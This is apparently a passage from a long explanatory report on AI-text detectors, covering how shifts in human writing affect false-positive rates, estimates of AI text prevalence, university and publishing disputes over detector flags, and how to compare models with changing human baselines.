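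The researchers also tested a popular method by Liang and colleagues, which estimates what share of a whole collection is AI text without judging each item. When its human training text came only from 2010, the method estimated that 2.3% of the sentences in human abstracts from 2010 were AI-generated, and 15.1% of those in abstracts from 2020. Both figures should have been essentially zero. Kobak and colleagues guard against this kind of error by extending earlier trends in word use, an adjustment that a fixed detector doesn't make.

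Chatbots can't have caused any of this drift, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. The simulation shows that detectors are fragile when human writing changes for any reason, but it doesn't show how much AI has changed human writing or how many false positives that change has caused. Some of the drift may come from changes in topic rather than style, because researchers wrote about different things in 2020 than in 2010.

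It is still striking that human writing was mistaken for AI output, rather than the reverse. One plausible reason is that today's models learned from a great deal of recent text, so a detector trained to tell their output from human writing from 2010 may learn to treat newer wording in general as a sign of AI. Juzek and Ward found that most of the words ChatGPT overuses were already becoming more common before its release, which fits this explanation. A detector trained on text from 2022 is only about four years out of date, so this steady drift should have caused fewer errors so far. However, if people are now picking up wording from chatbots, their writing is becoming more like the AI text that detectors look for.

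### Learning from unlabelled new text

Developers can retrain a detector when a new model comes out, because they can generate as much of its text as they need. Retraining for a change in human writing is harder, because it normally requires recent text reliably labelled as human-written. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement with test-time adaptation, in which the detector learns from the unlabelled texts it has to classify.

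The program takes known AI rewrites of abstracts from the year in question and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text from the same year. It estimates what share of the mixture is AI and sets aside that share, starting with the texts that look most like AI. It then retrains itself, using the rest as examples of current human writing, and repeats the process. If it estimates that 300 of 1,000 texts are AI, for instance, it uses the other 700 as its human examples, without anyone having to label them.

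With this method, the share of human sentences the detector recognised as human fell only slightly, from 90.2% in 2010 to 89.8% in 2020. A version that also learned from labelled human text from 2010 fell from 91.1% to 85.9%, possibly because the old examples made it less accurate on newer writing. Both did much better than the fixed detector, although the first version was worse at detecting AI text.

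The method needs a batch of texts, so a teacher with one suspicious essay can't use it. It worked in the simulation, where the researchers knew what kind of AI text was in the mixture and could supply more of the same, but in a real batch, students may have used several models and edited the results.

Human writers absorbing AI wording would be a more basic problem, because the method assumes that the highest-scoring texts are all AI. If some people now write texts that score just as high, the program will count those texts as AI and leave them out of its examples of human writing. Convergence between human and AI text would also lower TV, and with it the best accuracy any detector could achieve. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap to keep narrowing as people learn from models' output, but they don't expect it to close completely.

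### The same documents before and after editing

Drift over ten years mixes changes in style, subject and authors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) looked at style more directly, using 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, an academic editing company where one of the three works. Each pair is a document written by a non-native English speaker between 2018 and 2025 and its revision by a native-speaking editor. Both versions have the same author and content, so a difference in a detector's score must come from the editing.

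Company rules barred editors from using AI to rewrite or paraphrase, but allowed AI-based tools for catching mechanical errors such as wrong punctuation. The edits were fairly extensive. In the typical document, the editor added or deleted text equal to 17.5% of the original's length.

Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. These are the shares that nine of them labelled as AI:

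| Detector | 2018–2022, original | 2018–2022, edited | 2023–2025, original | 2023–2025, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% | 25.8% | 27.4% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% | 22.1% | 24.1% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
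| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

False-positive rates on documents from before ChatGPT therefore ranged from almost 0% to 100%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since another table in the paper gives RADAR a rate of 88.3% for the same period.

The extreme results also reflect the threshold more than the detectors. Many of these programs don't produce a probability, so the researchers converted each program's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. Log-rank gave the average human document a score of about 0.98. It might still separate human from AI text at a threshold of, say, 0.99, but the study included no known AI text to test this. Without such text, Binoculars' near-perfect record doesn't show that it's a good detector either, since a program that never flags anything also has no false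 positives. Results from a free detector with a default threshold therefore call for caution.

The effects of editing are more informative, since the direction of a score change doesn't depend on the threshold. The same edits moved MAGE's scores toward human and those of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ toward AI. Heavier editing usually changed scores more. MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth. Polishing prose therefore has no consistent effect across detectors, although the average change was large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13. If people's writing becomes more polished, some detectors will wrongly flag more of it as AI and others will wrongly flag less.

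### What changed after 2022

RoBERTa and LastDE+ flagged more of the unedited documents after 2022 than before, and DetectLLM-LRR's rate rose from 0.1% to 0.4%. MAGE flagged less than half as many as before. Editing also had a weaker effect on most detectors after 2022. It lowered MAGE's rate by 13 percentage points in the earlier period but by only three in the later one. Park and colleagues suggest that editors have less to change because highly polished language has become more common.

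That could be true even if no one's own writing had changed. Authors may have polished their manuscripts with a chatbot before sending them to the company, which had no way of checking. Some of the "false positives" after 2022 would then be correct detections. MAGE's fall doesn't rule this out, because MAGE tends to label polished text as human, whether a person or a chatbot polished it.

The company's customers may also have changed. The collection contains about 21,000 pairs a year for 2018 to 2022 but only about 10,000 a year afterwards. If many customers switched from human editors to chatbots, those who stayed could differ from those who left in their English, their subject or their attitude to AI. So although the study is good evidence that style affects detectors' results, it can't show whether people picked up that style from AI.

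*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) has a similar problem with scientific abstracts, even though it uses commercial detectors. The study treats abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as human-written, so it can count flags on them as errors. The detectors flagged 9% to 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but the paper rightly doesn't count these as false positives. So many researchers now use AI to edit their work that most of the flags could be correct.

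### The case for detectors

The 13 programs in the editing study are a poor guide to the best current detectors. Ren and colleagues report that detectors can exceed 99% accuracy, even on single sentences, when the test texts resemble the training texts. The single-sentence claim is hard to reconcile with the results of their own small detector, which mislabelled about 14% of human sentences from the year it was trained on. The claim is well supported for longer texts.

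Large commercial detectors may also handle drift better, because they learn from millions of texts of many kinds. Ren and colleagues trained several models on abstracts from 2020 and used them to estimate AI use in 2023 and 2025. Their fixed models estimated an increase more than three times as large as their adaptive model did. Pangram, the commercial detector whose open version Pew used on web pages, gave a 2025 estimate close to the adaptive model's. This agreement is encouraging because the two systems work quite differently. But nobody knows the true share of AI text in those abstracts, and both systems could misclassify the writing of people who have absorbed AI wording.

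Tests on older human text also favour commercial detectors. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero labelled 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts from newer AI models without a single error. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran a much larger test. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English documents by people. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked to judge each text, flagged one. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's developer.)

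These documents come from public datasets, and the researchers kept only those whose human authorship they trusted, which favours older text. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising that a text is old. Desai and colleagues found some signs of this. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 used a date in the text to conclude that it must predate language models. But when the researchers replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, the three strongest models tested changed at most four of their verdicts, no more than when the researchers reran the test on the original documents. Dates alone can't explain the good results, although old topics and old-fashioned wording might still have helped.

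The test on newer writing used 1,000 American news articles published after the models' release. Among the 812 that Pangram labelled as human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as AI, and the highest rate for any model was about 5%. Nobody verified who wrote the articles, so the test measures only agreement between detectors. It can't reveal human articles that all the detectors, or Pangram alone, mistake for AI.

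### Recent text that certainly came from people

A small test in *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to what is needed. In person, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members wrote 50 short stories. Each worked from an outline of a story that GPT-5.6 Sol had generated, without seeing the story itself. The researchers avoided online recruitment so that participants would be less likely to write with AI.

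Pangram 4 flagged four of the 50 stories, or 8%. Its average false-positive rate on the paper's ordinary benchmarks was 0.3%, a rate at which four errors in 50 would be extremely unlikely. Two other detectors, EditLens and the researchers' own ProseLens, flagged none. Desai and colleagues later ran the newer Pangram 4.1 on the same stories, and it misclassified two of them, an accuracy of 96%.

The writers may have picked up a chatbot's style, but they were also following a chatbot's plot. A detector may respond to stock characters and tidy endings as well as to wording. Asking the same people to write stories from their own ideas could separate these explanations. The sample is also very small. Even if each story counts as independent, two errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5% to 14%, and no errors in 50 with a rate of up to about 7%.

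There is little evidence on how often detectors mistake present-day human writing for AI text. Good commercial detectors make very few mistakes on human text from before chatbots, and there is no sign that they now fail on a large scale. But apparently nobody has tested them on a large, varied sample of recent writing done under supervision, so a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 1% or 2% could easily have gone unnoticed.

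### Re-testing by date, genre and writer group

An institution can start by testing a detector on its own old documents. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) did this in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, using nearly 7,500 applications to an American public policy programme. They ran two detectors on essays from the three admissions rounds before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, counting only high-confidence AI labels, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers rejected looser settings, such as counting essays labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing, because these produced many more false positives.

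Their work shows that a test should match actual use in many details. Removing headings, essay questions and other stray text changed the label of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. It also matters whether the detector is used to judge single essays or people who submit several. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one essay from 4.9% of people who submit five. The tester should therefore fix the detector's version, the threshold, the cleaning of the text and the rule for combining several texts before looking at any results.

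Old documents give a baseline, but the institution also needs present-day writing done under supervision, preferably in answer to the same questions. If the two groups of writers are similar, the difference between their false-positive rates is the effect of human drift. Recent unsupervised submissions are unsuitable because a flag on one of them may be correct. The tester should also include text from current AI models, because otherwise a detector that has stopped flagging anything would appear to have improved.

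A detector needs a separate test for each genre, using texts of the length people normally submit. A low false-positive rate on 500-word admissions essays is weak evidence of a low rate on lab reports or two-sentence survey answers. If professional editing is common, the test should include both edited and unedited texts, because editing can raise or lower a score, as seen in the Wordvice documents.

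A detector's average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups of writers. Schnell describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. But Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants, and a study of detectors built for essays in a graduate admissions test found no disadvantage for non-native speakers. These studies tested different detectors on different essays, so their results don't contradict each other, and an institution can't assume that any of them applies to its own students.

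People who read a lot of chatbot output are another group worth testing separately. In the earlier example with normal distributions, suppose a tenth of writers change and their mean score rises by 2. The detector would wrongly flag 37% of their texts, but its overall false-positive rate would be only 4.6%. If the same average rise across all writers (0.2) were spread evenly among them, the overall rate would be 1.7%.

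A re-test at a university might produce results like these, which are invented:

| Sample | Texts, one per student | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays from 2019 to 2021 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Supervised essays from 2026 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% |
| – by students who rarely use chatbots | 300 | 4 | 1.3% |
| – by students who use chatbots daily | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |

The university would have good reason to stop relying on its old figure of 1%. The gap between the two groups of students wouldn't prove that chatbots had influenced the heavy users' writing, since those students might be studying different subjects or writing in a second language.

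Each group needs enough texts to give a useful estimate of the false-positive rate. When a detector flags none of n human texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 texts without a single flag, and showing that it's below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Several texts by the same person provide less evidence than the same number by different people. Most institutions can't collect 3,000 supervised essays for every group, so they may have to share samples or accept that they can't confirm a very low rate.

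If the false-positive rate has risen, the institution can raise the threshold, but it should then measure recall again and check the new threshold on texts other than those used to choose it. If one group's rate remains too high, the institution may have to stop using the detector for that kind of work. Even when the rate is low, the chance that a flagged writer used AI also depends on how common AI use is.

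The test needs repeating when the detector or the popular chatbots change. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised only 34% of its abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it had been nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's developer reported a much higher rate for GPT-5.4, 99.5%, perhaps because its test used longer texts or different prompts. An update to Pangram in May greatly improved its results in Ren and colleagues' test. A similar update could also change the false-positive rate, so each new version should be tested again on human text.

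## Deciding what a detector result shows

A teacher or editor uses a detector to judge one text, while a researcher may use it to estimate prevalence, the share of AI text in a collection. Both need the detector's recall and false-positive rate, but they use them in different calculations.

### The chance that a flag is correct

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are AI-written, with a detector that has 95% recall. On average it flags 47.5 of the 50. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9.5 of the 950 essays that students wrote themselves, so about 83% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 5%, it wrongly flags 47.5 essays, and only half of its flags are correct. The general formula is:

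chance that a flag is correct = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The results are better when more of the essays are AI-written:

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 50 | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 8 | 96% |
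| 200 | 5% | 190 | 40 | 83% |

A university could therefore miss the effect of changes in its students' own writing. If those changes raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% while AI use rose from 50 essays to 200, the share of flags that were correct would stay at 83%, but the number of students wrongly flagged would rise from about 10 to 40.

A score such as "98% AI-generated" doesn't replace this calculation. Schnell points out that the number may be the share of sentences that look like AI, a ranking against other texts, or a raw score converted to a percentage. Even a score meant as a probability depends on how common AI text was among the texts used to calibrate it.

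Universities seldom know what share of essays are AI-written, but they can still estimate the maximum number of wrong flags. If students had written all 1,000 essays themselves, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10 wrong flags. So if the detector flags 57 essays, at most about 18% of the flags should be wrong. This maximum depends on the false-positive rate. If the rate has risen to 5%, as many as 50 of the 57 flags could be wrong.

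*Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors at Washington State University, estimates the number of wrong flags. The university scanned 148,547 pieces of work in autumn 2024, so if 1% were wrongly flagged, there would be almost 1,500 wrong flags. Calculating the share of flags that were wrong would also require the total number of flags.

If a teacher checks only essays that already sound like AI, a larger share of them will probably be AI-written, which makes a flag more trustworthy. But the human essays in that group are the ones most like AI text, so the detector will wrongly flag more of them than its usual false-positive rate suggests. The same is true of essays by students who have picked up wording from chatbots. In the invented re-test, the false-positive rate for daily chatbot users was 10%. At that rate, only a third of flags would be correct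 if 5% of essays were AI-written.

### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

The texts that a detector flags are a mixture of AI texts it has caught and human texts it has mistaken for AI. The correction has the same form as the earlier formula for estimating AI use from word counts:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Pew's detector flagged 35% of dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Assuming 95% recall, a false-positive rate of 1% implies that about 36% of the pages were AI-generated, and a rate of 5% implies about 33%. The first estimate exceeds the flagged share because the detector would miss more AI pages than the number of human pages it wrongly flagged. A lower recall would change the estimate more. If it were only 80%, perhaps because many pages were lightly edited, a false-positive rate of 1% would imply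 43%.

False positives have a larger effect when the detector flags fewer texts. For the 10% of all pages that Pew's detector flagged in July 2026, the same two false-positive rates give 9.6% and 5.6%.

Changes in how people write can look like growth in AI use if researchers don't know that the detector's false-positive rate has risen and so subtract too few false positives. Suppose 20% of texts are AI-written in both of two years and the detector catches 95% of them, but its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%. The flagged share rises from 19.8% to 23%. Using the old rate for both years gives estimates of 20% and 23.4%, even though AI use didn't change. In a collection with no AI text, the same mistake would produce an estimate of 4.3%.

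Changes in how people write can also distort estimates of the share of AI text in a collection, even when the method doesn't judge individual texts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes such a method for peer reviews. The researchers measured word use in old human reviews and in reviews that a model wrote from the same instructions, then calculated which mixture of the two best fitted recent reviews. They tested the method on artificial mixtures with known shares of AI text. But if the human text in those mixtures is also old, the test can't reveal errors caused by later changes in how people write.

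Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made a more thorough correction, using 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated false-positive rates mainly from pages published before 2022, when AI text was still rare. They allowed these rates to differ by detector, language, length and type of site, and to shift in later years. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

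The 24% estimate is more than twice Pew's 10%, although both teams used Open Pangram. False positives can't explain the gap, because correcting for them would lower Pew's figure. The detector would have to miss about 60% of the AI pages in Pew's sample for the true share there to be 24%. Some of the gap may come from the choice of pages, since Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages.

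Pages from before 2022 can't show how much the false-positive rate has changed since. By the formula, each percentage point added to that rate would lower an estimate of 24% by about 0.8 points. Visokay and colleagues found that prevalence had risen by 8.1 points a year since January 2025, so the false-positive rate would have to rise by about ten points a year for human drift to produce all of that growth. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, a far less accurate detector took ten years to get 13 points worse, so most of the measured growth is probably real.

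### Abstracts from before and after ChatGPT

The University of Notre Dame study *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* shows why flags on recent text are hard to interpret. The researchers ran published abstracts through two commercial detectors, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the false-positive rate on such text is probably below about 1%. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. The researchers don't call these flags false positives, because some of the recent abstracts may have been written with AI.

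To test how the detectors respond to light AI editing, researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to sound "better and more human-like". Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80.1% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 37.6% and 48.5%. When Gemini instead wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%. A flag therefore can't show whether AI wrote the text or only rephrased it.

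The paper concludes that honest writers risk punishment for permitted editing. That conclusion follows only where the rules let a chatbot rewrite whole passages, because the researchers' instructions, as they acknowledge, went beyond correcting grammar. Trying to catch lighter editing also increases false positives. The loosest GPTZero setting that Isley and colleagues rejected raised the detector's false-positive rate on old admissions essays about tenfold.

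In the Notre Dame study, the share of recent abstracts flagged varied widely by discipline. Each cell gives Pangram's result first and GPTZero's second:

| Discipline | Originals flagged | AI-edited versions flagged | Implied share with AI editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% | 3% / 2% |
| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% | 14% / 17% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% | 28% / 28% |
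| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% | 29% / 26% |
| All | 14.9% / 8.9% | 80.1% / 48.5% | 19% / 18% |

The implied shares aren't in the paper but come from the prevalence formula, assuming a false-positive rate of zero and recall equal to the share of AI-edited versions flagged. Based on these shares, the detectors' better recall in theology explains little of its difference from chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, or their own writing may now cause more false positives. Detector scores were higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, which could make false positives more likely in theology. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts, so a scholarly style can't be the whole explanation.

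The correction also brings the detectors' rates nearly into agreement, from 14.9% and 8.9% to 19% and 18%. One would expect this if AI had edited most of the flagged abstracts much as Gemini did. The agreement doesn't prove that AI edited them, because the samples are small and people who had absorbed enough AI wording might raise both detectors' rates in the same proportion.

### Whether schools should use detectors

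Washington State University cancelled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis lists six other research universities that have banned its use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. He also reports that 33% of Washington State's AI hearings between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector result was the only evidence. Those findings mean that nobody had proved the accusations, not that the students were innocent.

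According to Undark (2025), more than 16,000 institutions license Turnitin's software, though some may not use its AI detector. Instructors need some way to investigate suspicious work. The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records that faculty would have benefited from more notice of the cancellation. Instructors' own judgment may be no safer than a detector, since Davis cites research in which even experienced AI users wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts.

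A compromise is to let a flag start an inquiry but not settle it. Even Turnitin advises against using its detector to accuse students, according to the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, goes further and wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. He relies partly on the 61% false-positive rate that older detectors had on essays by non-native speakers, which is weak evidence about current ones. His other argument, which doesn't depend on error rates, rests on research for England's higher education regulator that found students can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with AI and little effort of their own.

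A New York case shows the risk of a university relying heavily on a detector score. Turnitin gave an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. In January 2026 a judge annulled the university's finding against him and ordered it to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). The university had ignored his detector results, denied him an adviser and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The professor had also written an email that undermined the accusation. The judge did not rule on who wrote the essay. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also considered the essay's content.

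Other disputes are no more informative about error rates. Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused* that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for alleged AI use. A University of Michigan student is suing over discipline that she says penalised writing traits related to her disabilities. In the July ruling described in Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), the court decided only that she couldn't sue anonymously.

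### Disputes in publishing

Publishers and agents can drop a book without a hearing. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the US edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in the UK. Pangram had flagged about 78% of the text as AI-generated. The author, Mia Ballard, denies writing with AI and says an editor used it to revise an earlier, self-published version, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report. If she is right, the public was wrong to think she wrote with AI, even though the detector may have been correct about the text.

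In November 2026, a UK publisher's Pangram scan led an agent to withdraw Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, and foreign deals began to fall through, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). The agent wrote in a letter reprinted by Schmidt that Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but that a "significant question-mark" remained over the book. Two other detectors reportedly didn't flag it. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Mertens denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel.

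In July 2026, Jerry Falade lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million, although he offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages about the novel. His agents said parts of his account had changed and they could no longer substantiate it, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). Nobody has publicly established who wrote any of these books, so they can't be counted as confirmed false positives or confirmed detections.

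The Authors Guild opposes making writers prove that they didn't use AI. Publishers, however, may be buying a text whose origin they can't verify. Detectors are easier to defend as a way of choosing which manuscripts to examine more closely. A study quoted on Slashdot found that journal editors were twice as likely to reject submissions before peer review if Pangram had flagged the abstract. This suggests that flagged submissions tend to have something editors dislike, but that could be poor research or the same style that Pangram flags.

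### Drafts, revision history and interviews

The strength of any evidence depends on how much more likely it is if AI wrote the text than if a person did. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is 95 times as likely to flag an AI-written text as a human-written one. If 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the odds that any one essay is AI-written start at 1 to 19. A flag raises them to 5 to 1, which is the 83% probability in the table.

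Now suppose the student has a revision history that shows the essay growing over several days. If 80% of students who wrote their own essays could produce such a history, but only 10% of those who used AI could, the history would be eight times as likely to come from a student who wrote the essay. The odds that this student used AI would fall to 5 to 8, a probability of about 38%. The 80% and 10% are invented, and measuring the real percentages would require essays whose origin is known.

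Multiplying the odds like this works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A revision history doesn't depend on whether the prose sounds like AI, so it remains just as reliable when people write more like AI. A second detector may make the same mistakes as the first. Visokay and colleagues didn't treat the commercial Pangram 4 as an independent check on Open Pangram because the two programs' errors were too closely related. A clean result can also be weak evidence that AI wasn't used. GPTZero missed about half of the recent AI-edited abstracts in the Notre Dame study, so a clean result from it would only roughly halve the odds of such editing.

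Separate drafts show how an argument or plot developed, but a model can produce drafts too. A continuous revision history is stronger evidence because it shows when each sentence appeared and whether a large block was added at once. But neither a revision history nor a keystroke record can rule out that the writer retyped chatbot text. A missing revision history doesn't prove AI use, because many writers work by hand, dictate notes or move between files.

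File metadata can also suggest that a writer used AI without showing how. The Canadian publisher Boréal defended Thélyson Orélien when he denied using AI for a prize-winning novel, as Stargardter and Cheng (2026) reported in *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*. A month later it dropped him, after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how AI had been used, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026). Such markers might come from a tool that wrote a chapter or from one that corrected its spelling.

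An interview can produce new evidence, whereas a detector can only analyze the finished text. Schnell compares the interview with Turing's imitation game, in which the questioner can choose each question based on the last answer. A teacher can ask why a student chose a source, what they argued in an earlier version or how the conclusion would change if a premise were false. Good answers show that the student understands the work, but not who wrote the sentences. A student may also answer poorly because of nerves, a disability or limited fluency in the language of the interview.

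The pressure of an accusation can also distort a student's answers. *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a French-born student alleges that Yale tried to coerce him into falsely confessing to using AI in an exam. An interviewer should therefore ask about the work before asking for an admission. If the rules allow some AI help, the interviewer also needs to ask which tools the student used and what those tools changed, because a student who understands an argument may still have had a chatbot write it up.

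## Comparing models with people when the people have changed

The claim that a model writes or works as people do can refer to people before chatbots, people today working without AI, or people today using their usual tools. The first group can be measured with a frozen reference collected before chatbots, the second with work done under supervision, and the third with ordinary work. A model can match one group without matching the others.

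*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, let its human baseline participants use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that built the AI entries. It presents this baseline as a response to the shortage of non-AI baselines, but it compares a model working alone with people who may have had that model's help. On most tasks, the model did worse than the better of two human attempts, but this doesn't show how it would compare with an unaided person.

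*TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in experimental research, separates the two kinds of work more carefully. Its 24 experts had the same AI coder as the systems they competed with, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 Prolific participants could search for information with AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. That rule allows anything from no AI help to a great deal, so it's hard to say which people the baseline represents.

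### Two ways for a gap to shrink

Suppose 10% of human texts and 30% of a model's texts contain a certain feature. A few years later, the figures are 16% for people and 22% for a newer model. The gap has fallen from 20 percentage points to 6, so the newer model looks much more human. But people account for 6 of the 14 points closed, and the model for only 8. Comparing each model with each human sample gives four gaps:

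| | Old human sample (10%) | New human sample (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (30%) | 20 points | 14 points |
| New model (22%) | 12 points | 6 points |

The gap drops by 8 points within each column, where only the model changes, and by 6 points within each row, where only the people change. A researcher who compares each model only with people of its own time sees the gap fall from 20 points to 6, but can't tell how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from the people. Someone who uses only the frozen reference finds a remaining gap of 12 points, which correctly measures how far the model is from people as they were but is twice its gap with people today.

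Researchers should therefore score old and new models against old and new human samples and report all four results. Every person and model should get the same task, and the same program should score all the texts. Developers withdraw old models, so researchers also need to save the models' outputs while they can. The human samples need to be large enough too, because the rise from 10% to 16% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points with 100 texts in each sample, and about three with 1,000. The split also assumes that none of the new participants secretly used a chatbot.

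If the score isn't a simple difference, the split can depend on which change we count first. Measured as a ratio, the model's rate falls from 3 times the human rate to about 1.4 times. The change in people accounts for 69% of that fall if we count it first, but 51% if we count the model's change first. Neither order is more correct, which is another reason to publish the four results instead of a single percentage.

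### Human-likeness scores

Human-likeness scores usually combine many features. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes one that compares model text with human text of the same register, meaning the kind of text, such as news or conversation. The method turns each text into a list of standardised feature values and then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two collections. In its squared form, this is:

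MMD² = average similarity between human texts + average similarity between model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

The similarity of two texts is close to 1 when their features nearly match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A setting called the bandwidth controls how fast it falls. If people and the model write alike, the three averages are about equal and the MMD is near 0.

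The researchers published their human samples and bandwidths so that others could score new models on the same scale. Since neither changes, a lower score means a model has moved closer to those texts, but not necessarily to the way people write today. Anyone could measure how human writing has drifted by putting a new human sample through the same procedure, as if it came from a model, and finding its distance from the old sample. The bandwidths should stay the same, because re-estimating them would change the scale. It would also help to score one half of the old sample against the other, to see how much two samples of the same people's writing differ by chance.

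When writing is measured on many features, human writing can also change without becoming more like model writing. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much human and model writing shifted over time. Human writing shifted more in meaning and emotional tone in about 68% to 80% of matched comparisons, while model writing shifted more in vocabulary in about three quarters of them. A score based on vocabulary may therefore miss much of the change in human writing, and a score based on meaning may pick up new subjects as well as new writing habits.

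Some scores compare models with the results of earlier research. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) has AI agents take part in reconstructions of published experiments. If an agent's behaviour differs from the published result, the agent may be unlike people, or people may have changed since the study. *CogArena* (2026), also built on behavioural experiments, records the source of every human figure. The researchers calculated 24 of the 31 numerical baselines from participant data released by the original authors. They also warn that the pictures in their visual recognition task are probably easier than the original photographs, so people would probably beat the baseline on the new version. A higher score from a new human sample therefore wouldn't be enough to show that people had improved.

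Other scores depend on judges. In *MirrorBench* (2026), by Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, language models judge how well other models imitate chatbot users. The paper includes comparisons between two human texts, which show how the judge scores when neither text is artificial. Pairing an old human text with a recent one would extend this check. A judge that consistently favoured the old text would be penalising present-day people for how they write.

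In *HAL* (2026), 69 people each made five comparisons. For each one, they chatted with two models side by side and chose the one that seemed more human. They had no human chat partner to compare the models with, so they had to rely on their own idea of how a person writes. Judges in a Turing test also chat with a real person, but they still depend on that idea.

### How often judges mistake people for machines

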